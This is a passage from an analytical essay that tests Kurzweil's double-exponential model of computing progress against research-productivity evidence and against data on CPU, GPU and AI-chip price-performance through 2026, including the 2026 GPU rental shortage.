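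dW/dt = c₁c₂·W

Knowledge (W) then grows by a constant percentage each year, and so does V, because V is proportional to W. The law of accelerating returns is named for the feedback in which each generation of computers helps to build the next. This feedback therefore produces only ordinary exponential growth, which is a straight line on the chart.

To get the second exponential, Kurzweil added the resources that people devote to computing, N, and assumed that they grow exponentially too:

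N = c₃·e^(c₄·t)

dW/dt = c₂·N·V

N is an amount of money and V is computing power per unit of money, so their product is the total computing power in use. Replacing N and V gives:

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄·t)·W

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂N. It rises in step with resources, so it doubles whenever they double. The solution is:

W = W₀·exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄·t))

The logarithm of this expression is a constant plus an exponential, which is the double exponential L = c + k·e^(g·t), with g equal to c₄. The second level of growth comes entirely from the assumption about money. If N were constant, L would follow a straight line over time.

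### The network version

Kurzweil also derived the curve without mentioning resources. He started from the value of a network such as the internet. Bob Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet system for connecting computers, had proposed that a network with n users has a value proportional to n². Kurzweil thought this too generous. If the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but doesn't double, so he made the value to each user proportional to log n and the total value proportional to n·log n. Applying the same idea to knowledge, he wrote:

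dW/dt = W + W·ln W

Kurzweil gave the solution as W = exp(e^t), which is exact when the right-hand side is only W·ln W. The extra W term multiplies the solution by a constant, so it is still a double exponential.

In this version, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level, so each tenfold improvement adds the same amount to the growth rate. In Kurzweil's fitted formula, each tenfold improvement adds about 2.8 percentage points to the yearly logarithmic growth rate, which rises from 17% in 1900 to 57% in 2000. But every double exponential has this property, and nothing about networks predicts the figure of 2.8, so the match doesn't support the explanation.

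The derivation also depends on treating knowledge like the users of a network. Kurzweil gave no reason why doubling what engineers know should have the same effect as doubling the number of people online. The result also depends on the rule chosen for how a network's value grows with its number of users, n. If value grows as n², as in Metcalfe's law, the same reasoning gives dW/dt = W², and W reaches infinity at a finite date. If value is proportional to n, W grows as an ordinary exponential.

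### How the model avoids infinity

The appendix includes two kinds of equation in which knowledge, W, reaches infinity on a fixed date. In one, W grows at the rate C^W, where C is a constant greater than one, so it rises slowly for a long time and then very rapidly. In the other, W grows at the rate W^a, where a is greater than one. Kurzweil rejected both, as described earlier. But finite matter and energy would eventually stop a double exponential too, and the tests by Nagy and colleagues could not distinguish a double exponential from a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date.

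Kurzweil's premises lead more readily to growth that becomes infinite in a finite time than to the curve he chose. He called his assumption that V is proportional to W conservative, because most innovations multiply computing power instead of adding to it. His examples include pipelining, in which a processor starts one instruction before it has finished the last, and better wiring inside the chip. Suppose that W counts such innovations, that each multiplies V by C, and that their pace is proportional to V. Then V is proportional to C^W, and so is dW/dt, which gives the explosive equation he rejected.

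In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil also wrote that people devote more resources to a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and that this feedback causes the second level of growth. His equations leave the feedback out, since N grows at a fixed rate whatever happens to V. If N instead rose with V, for example in proportion to V^b, knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to W^(1+b) and reach infinity in finite time for any positive b. The model gives a double exponential only because it treats innovations as additive and assumes that resources grow at a fixed rate.

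### A doubling every twelve hours

If the model is right, g in Kurzweil's fitted formula should equal the growth rate of resources. The fitted value of g is about 1.2% a year (ln 3.4 ÷ 100 = 0.0122).

Resources for computing would then have grown only 3.4-fold in the twentieth century. World population grew by about that much, from roughly 1.6 billion to 6.1 billion, but Kurzweil's N is an amount of money, which his appendix puts at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005.

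Spending on computing grew far faster than 1.2% a year. Tuomi cites a figure of 18% a year for semiconductor shipments between 1958 and 2002, and Kurzweil accepts it. At that rate:

- shipments double every ln 2 ÷ ln 1.18 = 0.693 ÷ 0.166 = 4.2 years;
- over the 44 years they grow by a factor of 1.18⁴⁴, or about 1,450.

In the model, the growth rate of price-performance rises by the same factor of 1,450. Kurzweil's formula has price-performance doubling every 2.0 years in 1958, so the model implies a doubling every twelve hours by 2002. But the formula gives a doubling time of 1.2 years for 2002.

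Inflation doesn't explain the gap. If the 18% is in current dollars, correcting for American inflation of about 4% a year leaves 13%, and the predicted doubling time in 2002 is still about three days. Even if the input grew only 3% a year, roughly as fast as the American economy, the growth rate would double every 23 years, compared with every 57 years in the formula.

Nordhaus's reconstruction fits the model even less well. In his record, price-performance grew half as fast in 1975–1985 as in 1955–1965. Shipments growing at 18% a year would have risen 27-fold between the midpoints of those decades.

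So Kurzweil's explanation and his formula can't both be right as they stand. Rising resources may still have helped speed computing up, but their effect must have been much weaker than in the equations.

### When returns diminish

Economists who study research use a more general equation than Kurzweil's:

dW/dt = c·N^λ·W^φ

Kurzweil's model is the special case in which λ and φ both equal one. The exponent λ determines how much extra research a given increase in resources produces. Doubling the number of engineers may produce less than double the discoveries because some engineers duplicate each other's work, an effect known as "stepping on toes". The exponent φ determines how much existing knowledge helps people find more. It also covers the contribution of computers, because computing power is proportional to knowledge in the model.

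A low λ would help Kurzweil's theory. If φ stays at one, growth is still double-exponential, but the growth rate rises only λ times as fast as resources. Matching the fitted formula to shipments requires a λ of 0.0122 ÷ 0.166, or about 0.07, so doubling spending would raise the growth rate by only 5%. That response is very weak but not absurd. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI, allows values from 0.0625 to 1 for investment in hardware research, with a default of 0.14.

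The theory is much more sensitive to φ, as the table shows.

| Power of existing knowledge (φ) | Constant resources | Exponentially growing resources |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Growth slows, as a power of time | Ordinary exponential growth in the long run |
| Exactly 1 | Ordinary exponential growth | Double-exponential growth |
| Above 1 | Infinite at a finite date | Infinite at an earlier date |

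Dividing the equation by W shows why a φ below one rules out lasting acceleration. The growth rate of knowledge is then c·N^λ ÷ W^(1−φ), which rises with resources and falls as knowledge accumulates. These effects balance when knowledge grows at λ ÷ (1 − φ) times the rate of resources. If λ is one, φ is 0.8 and resources grow 7% a year, knowledge growth settles at 35% a year.

A lasting double exponential therefore requires φ to be exactly one. A value slightly below one could produce nearly the same growth over a century, so slightly diminishing returns wouldn't by themselves refute the theory. But Kurzweil gave no reason why φ should be so close to one, and the evidence suggests it is somewhat lower. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, summarizes two analyses that pooled many earlier estimates for research in general. They found fairly strong diminishing returns to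 research inputs and weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas. *GATE* also assumes that hardware gets harder to improve as it gets better.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides direct evidence about chips. It tests the assumption, common in theories of economic growth, that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving by a fixed percentage each year. In that case, the growth rate equals a constant times the number of researchers. Kurzweil's equation has the same form, with resources in place of researchers.

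"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) divides the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment by the wage of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. If each researcher had stayed as productive as in 1971, transistor counts would have been growing 18 times as fast by 2014, doubling about every six weeks.

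Research productivity fell by a factor of 8 if each firm's spending counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, and by a factor of 26 on a broader definition. Missing early spending would exaggerate the decline, so the economists included firms that are less prominent today, such as Fairchild. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the total in 1971. Help from other fields, such as materials science, can't explain the decline, because it would make chip researchers look more productive.

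Bloom and colleagues estimated the strength of diminishing returns by dividing the yearly fall in productivity, 7%, by the yearly growth in transistor counts, 35%, which gives 0.2, or a φ of 0.8. They assumed their equation holds when deriving this number, so reproducing steady growth with it doesn't test the equation. The number can still be used to compare computing with other fields. The same measure is 3.4 for the American economy as a whole and as high as 7.2 for corn yields. Among the cases they examined closely, chips came nearest to Kurzweil's assumption of constant returns, apart from one of two measures for cotton, where productivity rose.

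*Must-Read*, a short commentary from Equitable Growth, argues that it is odd to treat exponential growth as the natural baseline. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it is not surprising that the next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers as the first did. Measured this way, each researcher now adds over a million times as much density as in the early 1970s. This is a fair objection to saying that ideas have become "harder" to find, but it doesn't support Kurzweil's equation, which requires each unit of resources to deliver the same percentage gain forever. The commentary gives a reason to doubt that it would.

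Kurzweil could also object that Bloom and colleagues measured transistor counts, while his chart shows speed per dollar, which did accelerate. In Nordhaus's record, speed per dollar grew 1.7 times as fast in 1995–2006 as in 1965–1975. But research effort growing 7% a year rises more than sevenfold in thirty years, so the growth rate of speed per dollar also rose much less than the model requires.

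Even with diminishing returns, the chart can bend upward for a while, because the growth rate takes time to settle. If φ is 0.8, research effort grows 7% a year, and price-performance starts out doubling every four years, then after two decades the doubling time falls to about 2.5 years. After four decades it is about 2.1 years, and it barely changes after that. In the early decades the chart would bend upward much as Kurzweil's does, but the acceleration would fade by itself. So a real bend, caused partly by growing resources, need not be the start of a double exponential.

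### Who pays for the growth?

If research must keep growing just to hold the pace steady, progress depends on continued funding. Tuomi argued that the chip industry had benefited from special economic conditions that could not last. For decades, the supply of technology shaped the industry's development, almost regardless of what users needed. He pointed out that Moore's 1965 forecast assumes unlimited demand and ignores the cost of designing chips and building factories. The microprocessor later spared chip makers much of the design cost, because one general-purpose chip could serve many uses and other companies wrote the software for each use. Tuomi called the industry a "laboratory of endogenous growth", meaning that much of its progress came from forces within its own cluster of firms.

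Kurzweil accepts that shipments grew rapidly, but he treats the inflow of money as part of the law of accelerating returns, since cheaper computing attracts more spending. That seems right for this period. Prices fell steeply while total revenue rose, so the amount of computing sold must have grown by a larger factor than the price fell. Bloom and colleagues also think research grew so fast in this industry because demand for better chips was so strong.

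But buyers may not keep responding so strongly, and the arithmetic supports Tuomi in the long run. An industry that starts at a thousandth of the economy and grows 18% a year, while the economy grows 7%, would be as large as the whole economy after about 70 years. Its growth has to slow well before then. With diminishing returns of 0.2, a fall in the growth of research effort from 7% a year to 3% would eventually lengthen the doubling time from two years to 4.6. Although Tuomi's argument doesn't date the slowdown, it undermines the assumption of a fixed c₄ in a formula meant to run to 2100.

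### One technology after another

Kurzweil's other argument, which doesn't need equations, appears in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He describes each technology as following an S-curve that levels off as its potential runs out. As the limit becomes apparent, pressure to find a replacement grows. Engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further and still maintain the vacuum, and transistors, which need no vacuum, replaced them. The chart's five technologies form a series of S-curves that together look like one continuous exponential. Writing in 2001, Kurzweil expected flat chips to reach their limits in ten to fifteen years and three-dimensional computing to follow as the sixth paradigm.

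Even if a new technology always takes over when the old one reaches its limits, this argument implies only that growth continues. If each technology adds four orders of magnitude in twenty years, growth averages 0.2 orders of magnitude a year indefinitely, which is a roughly straight line on a logarithmic plot. The line bends upward only if each new S-curve is steeper than the last, and pressure at the limits of the old technology doesn't explain why it would be. Kurzweil does claim in his 2001 essay that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade. But on his own list, vacuum tubes led computing for roughly fifteen years and separate transistors for about ten, while integrated circuits have led it for around sixty.

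The five computing technologies also give only four transitions, and if each had an even chance of success, all four would still succeed one time in sixteen. Computing is also a well-known example because its transitions succeeded. Airliners stopped getting faster, and no replacement took over. Kurzweil argues that communication now meets many of the needs that travel used to, so there is little pressure for a new paradigm in transport. That may be true, but a theory that can explain both success and failure afterwards is a weak guide to what will happen next.

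The dates don't fit the mechanism well either. Engineers invented the transistor in 1947, a year after the ENIAC was completed, when vacuum-tube computing had hardly begun. The integrated circuit followed in 1958 or 1959, just as the first transistor computers were reaching customers. According to Tuomi, Jack Kilby built the first chip in response to a US Army program for packing components into small modules. Both replacements existed long before computer makers had exhausted the older technology, so its limits did not prompt these inventions. The early dates are still encouraging, since they suggest that alternatives may be ready when someone needs them.

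In *Postscript Re*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curve he wanted. He wrote that a pessimist could start with Sputnik, continue with the Apollo missions and the space shuttle, end with the failed Mars probes of the 1990s, and conclude that space exploration was dying out. Lanier thought evolution and technology contain many exponential spurts, each with its own boundary. For example, dinosaurs grew larger in an arms race, but when it ended, other kinds of competition followed rather than a new race for size.

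Kurzweil replied that adding more machines only makes the trend clearer, and asked whether Lanier really thought some calculator from 1901 could beat a computer from 2001. This answers the charge for the rise in price-performance, since the rise survives when machines are added to the chart. It doesn't address the acceleration or settle how many paradigms there have been, which depends on how one groups the machines. Nordhaus used seven stages, and merging relays with the other electromechanical machines would leave Kurzweil with four paradigms and three transitions.

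### Ceilings

Modis accepts that technologies succeed one another but argues that their small S-curves together form one large S-curve, which also levels off. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, which came in three waves. These examples show that a series of S-curves can have an overall limit, but the limit for computing is much harder to identify than the number of stable elements or of places in Italy worth connecting by rail.

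S-curves do level off, but fitting one to the early part of a record is a poor way to find out where, as Modis's forecasts show. An S-curve that he fitted to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 correctly predicted that they would level off at a little over 2% of all deaths. But he was badly wrong about the internet. He wrote that the number of users had already reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, that the European Union would not rise much above 67%, and that the rest of the world would level off for a time at 33%. More than nine in ten Americans and Europeans now use the internet, as does a majority of people elsewhere. Modis also expected transistor counts to grow at most eightfold from their 2012 level. They grew roughly 32-fold over the next decade, close to their old pace.

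Physics gives a better reason to expect a ceiling, and Kurzweil doesn't deny that one exists. He wrote in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) that extending a trend is valid only if the paradigms needed to support it are available and will not saturate. *GATE* assumes that the current hardware paradigm will reach a maximum of between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ computations per dollar. If a machine runs for about three years, or 10⁸ seconds, this range equals 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ calculations per second per $1,000. Kurzweil's formula reaches the lower figure in late 2022 and the higher one in early 2034. His milestone for 2049, 10²⁶, is a million times the higher figure, so it would require a new paradigm.

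The range is wide because such limits are uncertain, but on a steep curve the date is much less uncertain. Tuomi went further and wrote that an order-of-magnitude error in the limits shifts the date by a few months at most. That seems too short, because at a doubling every two years, a tenfold error shifts the date by more than six years.

An approaching ceiling would be hard to see on the chart. Modis calculates that when an S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% above it. When the S-curve is halfway to its ceiling, the exponential is twice as high. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two is only 0.3 orders of magnitude, less than half the gap between the two transistor computers of 1959 compared earlier.

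## How fast has price-performance improved since 2000?

On most measures, price-performance has improved more slowly since 2000 than it did in the 1990s. For the AI chips that companies bought between 2023 and 2025, it doubled about every 1.7 years. Graphics chips in general have taken two to four years per doubling since the mid-2000s, and ordinary processors have taken longer. Nordhaus put the doubling time for 1995 to 2006 at 1.1 years.

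### AI chips, 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI tracks sales of AI chips, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs). GPUs, which engineers first designed for drawing images, carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch added up the computing power of the chips sold, across 24 models, and divided it by what buyers spent in constant 2025 dollars. It measured computing power as peak operations per second, from the maker's specifications, times the number of bits in each number, much as Jim Gray had.

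A dollar bought about 560 billion of these bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 trillion by the end of 2025. The fitted trend is price-performance growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years).

Price-performance grew 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022. Growth then rose to roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The three years of data include only this one big change of generation, so the fitted rate depends on where in that change the data start and end. From the first quarter to the last, price-performance rose 2.5-fold, a doubling every 2.1 years rather than 1.7.

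The mix of buyers also matters. In early 2025 about a tenth of the spending went to the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. It gave a third as much computing per dollar as the H100. Google's TPU v6e gave almost six times as much as the H100, partly because Epoch priced it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside customer would have paid.

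Price-performance improved at the same pace over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, from the Blackwell generation, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in about nine years, doubling every 1.7 years.

Both results are partly due to very short numbers. Halving the bits usually doubles a chip's speed, so multiplying speed by the number of bits is supposed to stop a chip from scoring higher just because it uses less precise numbers. But *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists the B300, a close relative of the GB300, at 14,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers and only 4,500 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Multiplied by the bits, the first figure is 56% higher than the second. Epoch's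 200-fold gain appears to use the 4-bit speed. By a rough calculation from Epoch's quarterly figures, rating the GB300 on 8-bit numbers would lengthen the fitted doubling time from 1.7 years to about 2.1.

### Did the shortage of 2026 change the trend?

Rents for AI chips rose sharply after Epoch's series ended. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise for the H100. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* gives the one-year contract prices behind that figure, which rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then suppliers had no chips left to rent by the hour.

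Rental prices kept rising into the autumn. In early September, an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, 22% more than a month earlier, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져* (정 [Jeong], 2026). The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chip models by 17% to 21% from October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices* (Scott, 2026).

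These rents are hard to measure precisely. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares that transaction price with a median advertised rate of $3.53 in the same month. The advertised rate is 29% higher, a larger gap than September's monthly rise.

Chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones appear, but *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) shows that between October 2024 and November 2026 the median posted rate fell only for the oldest group, from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour. It rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023, and from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released since 2024. The last increase reflects both higher prices and better hardware, because two of the four models in that group, the B300 and the RTX 5090, weren't yet on sale in October 2024.

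The amount of calculation a dollar of rent buys on an H100 fell 28% between October 2025 and March 2026. That is a drop of 0.14 orders of magnitude, or about ten months of progress at Epoch's rate. Switching to a newer chip didn't help much. On Ornn in September, Nvidia's B200 cost about 2.1 times as much as an H100 and had about 2.3 times the peak speed at the same precision.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, still gives a doubling time of 1.7 years. But the sales data behind that figure end in December 2025 and list only one price for nearly every chip, so the figure could not have reflected the shortage.

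If purchase prices had risen 40% in 2026, as H100 contract prices did, and companies had kept buying the same chips, the gain since early 2023 would shrink from 2.5-fold to 1.8-fold. The doubling time over the whole period would then be about four and a half years. The same price rise would barely affect a trend measured since 2000. It is too early to tell whether the 2026 rise is temporary or lasting, and Epoch's series is so short that it could look quite different after another year of data.

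### Nvidia's chips since 2007

Del Sozzo and colleagues cover a longer period, using data on 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They used peak speeds and release prices without adjusting for inflation. Price-performance grew 40.8% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, a doubling every 2.0 years, and 31.3% a year for 32-bit arithmetic, a doubling every 2.5 years. Adjusting for US inflation of about 2.5% a year would shorten the doubling times to 1.9 and 2.3 years.

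Chip speeds improved faster than price-performance, doubling every 1.4 years at 16 bits and every 1.7 years at 32 bits. Buyers didn't get the full benefit because release prices doubled about every five years. The gains of the late twentieth century generally hadn't required processors that were more expensive and used more power.

Some of the 16-bit growth came from changes that Nvidia can't repeat. Its datacenter chips had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic until 2016, so the study uses their 32-bit speeds for earlier years. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers together, which is the main operation in AI. The two changes raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Without that gain, speed per dollar would have doubled about every three years over the 18-year record. Excluding it may be too strict, since earlier paradigms on Kurzweil's chart also owed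 much of their progress to one-time inventions. Still, the 2.0-year figure shouldn't be read as the pace at which a fixed design improves.

Many scientific programs need 64-bit arithmetic, but among these chips, price-performance for it doubled only every 14 years on models with few 64-bit circuits. Nvidia has been using the space for circuits that handle shorter numbers, and its 2025 flagship also has few 64-bit circuits.

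### Ordinary processors, with Nordhaus's method

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, the Cambridge economists Coyle and Hampton (2023) set out to continue Nordhaus's series. They obtained his data workbook and followed his method for turning a purchase price into a cost per second of use. Their main data cover central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, from 2000 to 2022. They matched the chips' scores on the SPEC benchmarks to their prices in 2021 dollars. Nordhaus priced whole computers rather than just the chip, so their series doesn't strictly continue his.

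Their percentages are easy to misread. They reported yearly changes in the base-ten logarithm, multiplied by a hundred, so "8% per year" for recent GPUs means a price fall of about 17% a year. Converted to doubling times, their average for CPUs is:

- 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005;
- 3.4 years from 2005 to 2015;
- 21 years from 2015 to 2022.

The last figure overstates the slowdown. It averages four benchmarks, and on one of them, which times a single task using numbers with fractional parts, the cost of computing rose after 2015. The other three alone give a doubling time of just under eight years. Coyle and Hampton suggested that demand for this kind of computing, partly from AI, had pushed prices up, and that pandemic shortages may have raised them further.

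Until about 2004, smaller transistors needed less power, so each generation of chips could run faster without overheating. When that ended, manufacturers put several processing units, called cores, on each chip instead. Extra cores help a computer do many tasks at once but may not speed up a single task much. On the benchmark that runs many whole-number tasks at once, the doubling times in the three periods were 1.2, 2.8 and 5.9 years. For a single task, they were 2.7, 4.8 and 12.5 years.

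Coyle and Hampton wrote in the working paper's abstract that the decline in cost had slowed since the mid-2010s, "but not earlier". Their estimates don't fit this well, since the average doubling time more than doubled after 2005. The estimated doubling times also depend on where the breaks fall. When they moved the breaks to 2006, 2013 and 2017, the doubling time was 2.0 years in the first period and 2.4 in the second. Price-performance didn't improve from 2013 to 2017, then grew with a doubling time of 4.7 years. The published version, *21st century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), dates the slowdown from 2010. In all three accounts, CPUs improved more slowly at the end of the period than at the beginning.

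GPU price-performance improved faster, but its growth also slowed. Coyle and Hampton's rates, based on Epoch AI's data on 470 GPUs and measured at peak 32-bit speeds, imply a doubling every 2.1 years from 2006 to 2015 and every 3.7 years from 2015 to 2022.

The doubling time for computing as a whole depends on how much of it moved from CPUs to GPUs, and there are no good data on that. Coyle and Hampton estimated the combined doubling time for 2015 to 2022 under three assumptions. It is 16 years if GPUs reached only 5% of use by the end of the period, 5.1 years if their share followed that in the world's top 500 supercomputers, which reached 45%, and 3.6 years if it grew faster, to 50%. The last figure is slightly shorter than the doubling time for GPUs alone, because switching from a more expensive technology to a cheaper one lowers the average price even if neither gets any cheaper.

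Hampton (2023), in *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle*, estimated that the British prices of two popular kinds of server that Amazon rents out over the internet fell by more than 90% over a decade, after adjusting for inflation and better hardware. That implies a doubling time of about three years or less. The steepest fall came around late 2013, when Microsoft entered the market, so competition probably contributed. These price declines also slowed after the mid-2010s.

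### Earlier estimates

The slowdown was not obvious to everyone at the time. AI Impacts estimated a gain of 3.5 orders of magnitude from 2000 to 2014, or a doubling every 1.2 years, though growth seemed to fall off sharply in the last few years of that period. It read the estimate off Muehlhauser and Rieber's chart, which uses processor data from hardware review sites for the later years. Muehlhauser and Rieber doubted that the trend would last. One reason was "dark silicon", the part of a chip that has to stay switched off because powering all the transistors at once would overheat it.

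AI Impacts then looked at the cheapest computing available between about 2011 and 2017 and found that price-performance improved tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, or doubled every 3.0 to 4.8 years. It focused on GPUs because they were much cheaper per calculation than CPUs, cloud services or supercomputers. It used both peak speeds and measured scores from the testing company Passmark. Progress seemed slow throughout those years but did not appear to be slowing further. Grace (2017), who led the project, wrote that progress "tentatively looks slower than usual".

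Moravec also changed his mind. In 1998 he reported doubling times shrinking to a year, but in 2009 he wrote that cost reductions had slowed since 1990. The 1990 date is puzzling, because Nordhaus found some of the fastest progress on record between 1985 and 2006. A slowdown does agree with the later data on processors, though.

### Why the figures differ

Here are the main estimates as doubling times.

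| Source | Hardware | Price | Speed | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | AI chips, weighted by spending | Purchase, constant dollars | Peak, operations × bits | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacenter GPUs | Release, current dollars | Peak, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 2.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacenter GPUs | Release, current dollars | Peak, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 2.5 years |
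| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs | Purchase, constant dollars | Peak, 32-bit | 2006–2015 | 2.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs | Purchase, constant dollars | Peak, 32-bit | 2015–2022 | 3.7 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | Purchase, constant dollars | Measured, average of four tests | 2000–2005 | 1.5 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | Purchase, constant dollars | Measured, average of four tests | 2005–2015 | 3.4 years |
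| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | Purchase, constant dollars | Measured, average of four tests | 2015–2022 | 21 years |
| Hampton | Amazon cloud servers | Rent, constant dollars | Adjusted for better hardware | Decade to about 2022 | 3 years or less |
| AI Impacts | GPUs, cheapest available | Purchase | Peak 32-bit and measured | About 2011–2017 | 3.0–4.8 years |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | CPUs | Purchase, constant dollars | MIPS | 2000–2014 | 1.2 years |

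The two CPU series disagree most. From 2000 to 2014, Coyle and Hampton's average rates imply a total gain of 1.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.5 for Muehlhauser and Rieber. Even in the most favorable comparison, on the benchmark for many integer tasks, Coyle and Hampton's figure is 2.3. A likely reason is that MIPS counts how many instructions a chip can execute, while SPEC times complete programs, which also have to wait for data from memory. Coyle and Hampton's sample also leans toward expensive server chips, and cheap ones may have improved faster.

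GPUs have the same problem with memory. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory grew only 7.8% a year per dollar, doubling about every nine years. Programs that spend most of their time waiting for data will therefore have gained far less than the peak speeds suggest. Del Sozzo and colleagues used peak speeds because no benchmark covers the whole period, and Epoch's series, which also uses them, has the same limitation. The size of the effect in practice is hard to estimate because programmers also learn to fetch less data for each calculation.

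GPUs have outpaced CPUs partly because their work is easy to divide. If a job consists of a million independent multiplications, doubling the number of circuits nearly halves the time. Most office software is harder to divide. Once a chart switches from CPUs to GPUs, it shows the price of calculations that can run side by side, which is narrower than the general-purpose computing a mainframe customer bought in 1960.

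The measured rate of improvement also depends on the numerical precision of the calculations. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds throughout so that chips of different ages are comparable, but this leaves out much of what AI developers gained by moving to numbers with fewer bits. The doubling times in Del Sozzo and colleagues' two series differ by half a year only because of precision.

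Most of these series include only the price of the chip. Our World in Data's chart, for example, leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. For Nvidia's chips, performance per watt has improved faster than performance per dollar, so including electricity at a constant price would make progress look slightly faster. Rental prices include these costs and the supplier's profit, which is why they rise so quickly in a shortage.

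### The price of an AI answer

Estimates of how fast the price of AI is falling are much higher. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months.

This is the price of a result rather than of a calculation. If a new AI model gets the same score with a tenth of the calculations, the answer costs a tenth as much, even though no chip has become cheaper. At Epoch's own rate, better hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.5 a year. The remaining factor of almost nine comes from models that need fewer calculations, software that keeps the chips busier, and changes in AI companies' markups. The price of an answer could therefore easily have kept falling in 2026 while the rent of an H100 went up.

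The price of an answer usually matters most to users, but it doesn't belong on a chart of calculations per second per $1,000. A 13-fold yearly gain is 1.1 orders of magnitude, more than six times the yearly gain in Epoch's chip data on the same log scale. Joining the two series would create a sharp upward bend just because the unit changed.

### Shorter, steady or longer?

In like-for-like comparisons, price-performance doubling times have lengthened. They rose for CPUs on all four of Coyle and Hampton's benchmarks, and for GPUs after 2015. AI chips since 2023 have improved faster than GPUs did from 2015 to 2022, but their doubling time of 1.7 to 2.1 years is only about the same as that of GPUs before 2015.

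Comparing the 21-year doubling time for CPUs with Epoch's 1.7 years would give a misleading impression of spectacular acceleration. The two figures come from different hardware and different measures of speed, and one is an average over seven years while the other comes from three.

A fairer objection is that buyers don't stick with one kind of chip, so the trend should follow whatever is improving fastest. A rough version of that trend uses the table's rates for CPUs to 2006, GPUs to 2022 and AI chips to 2025. It gains about 3.5 orders of magnitude in 25 years, a doubling every 2.1 years. This leaves out the jump in price-performance at each switch, when buyers move to hardware that is already cheaper per calculation. If those jumps added another two orders of magnitude, the doubling time would be 1.4 years. They would have to multiply to a factor of about 2,000 to match the 1.1 years that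 Nordhaus found for 1995 to 2006, and more for the pace to have quickened.

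## Do today's computers lie on the curve Kurzweil published in 2005?

Today's computers lie well below the curve Kurzweil published in 2005. By his own later data, the best computer of 2023 delivered about an eightieth of the price-performance his formula gives for that year. Under the formula, computers would have reached the actual 2023 level at the start of 2017. Chips sold in 2025 are at least as far below the curve. Updated versions of the chart still look on trend, partly because a hundredfold shortfall is small on an axis that covers 20 orders of magnitude. Kurzweil himself now calls the trend a straight line.

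### Kurzweil's figure for 2023

Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) includes a new chart that runs from 1939 to 2023. Its vertical axis shows the most computations per second that one dollar could buy, adjusted to 2023 prices. According to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay on Kurzweil's forecasts, the data begin with the Z2, which Konrad Zuse built in Germany, and end with the TPU v5e, an AI chip that Google designed for its own data centres.

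In the venture capital firm Bessemer's 2024 interview *AI escape velocity*, Kurzweil put the two ends of the chart at 0.000007 and 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, a gain of about 19 quadrillion times, which he rounded to 20 quadrillion. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he gave nearly the same end points but a gain of 75 quadrillion, which doesn't follow from them. His TED talk, transcribed by The Singju Post, suggests that the larger number comes from a newer chip. He said in the talk that Nvidia had just brought out a chip that reached half a trillion, and dividing that by 0.000007 gives about 71 quadrillion.

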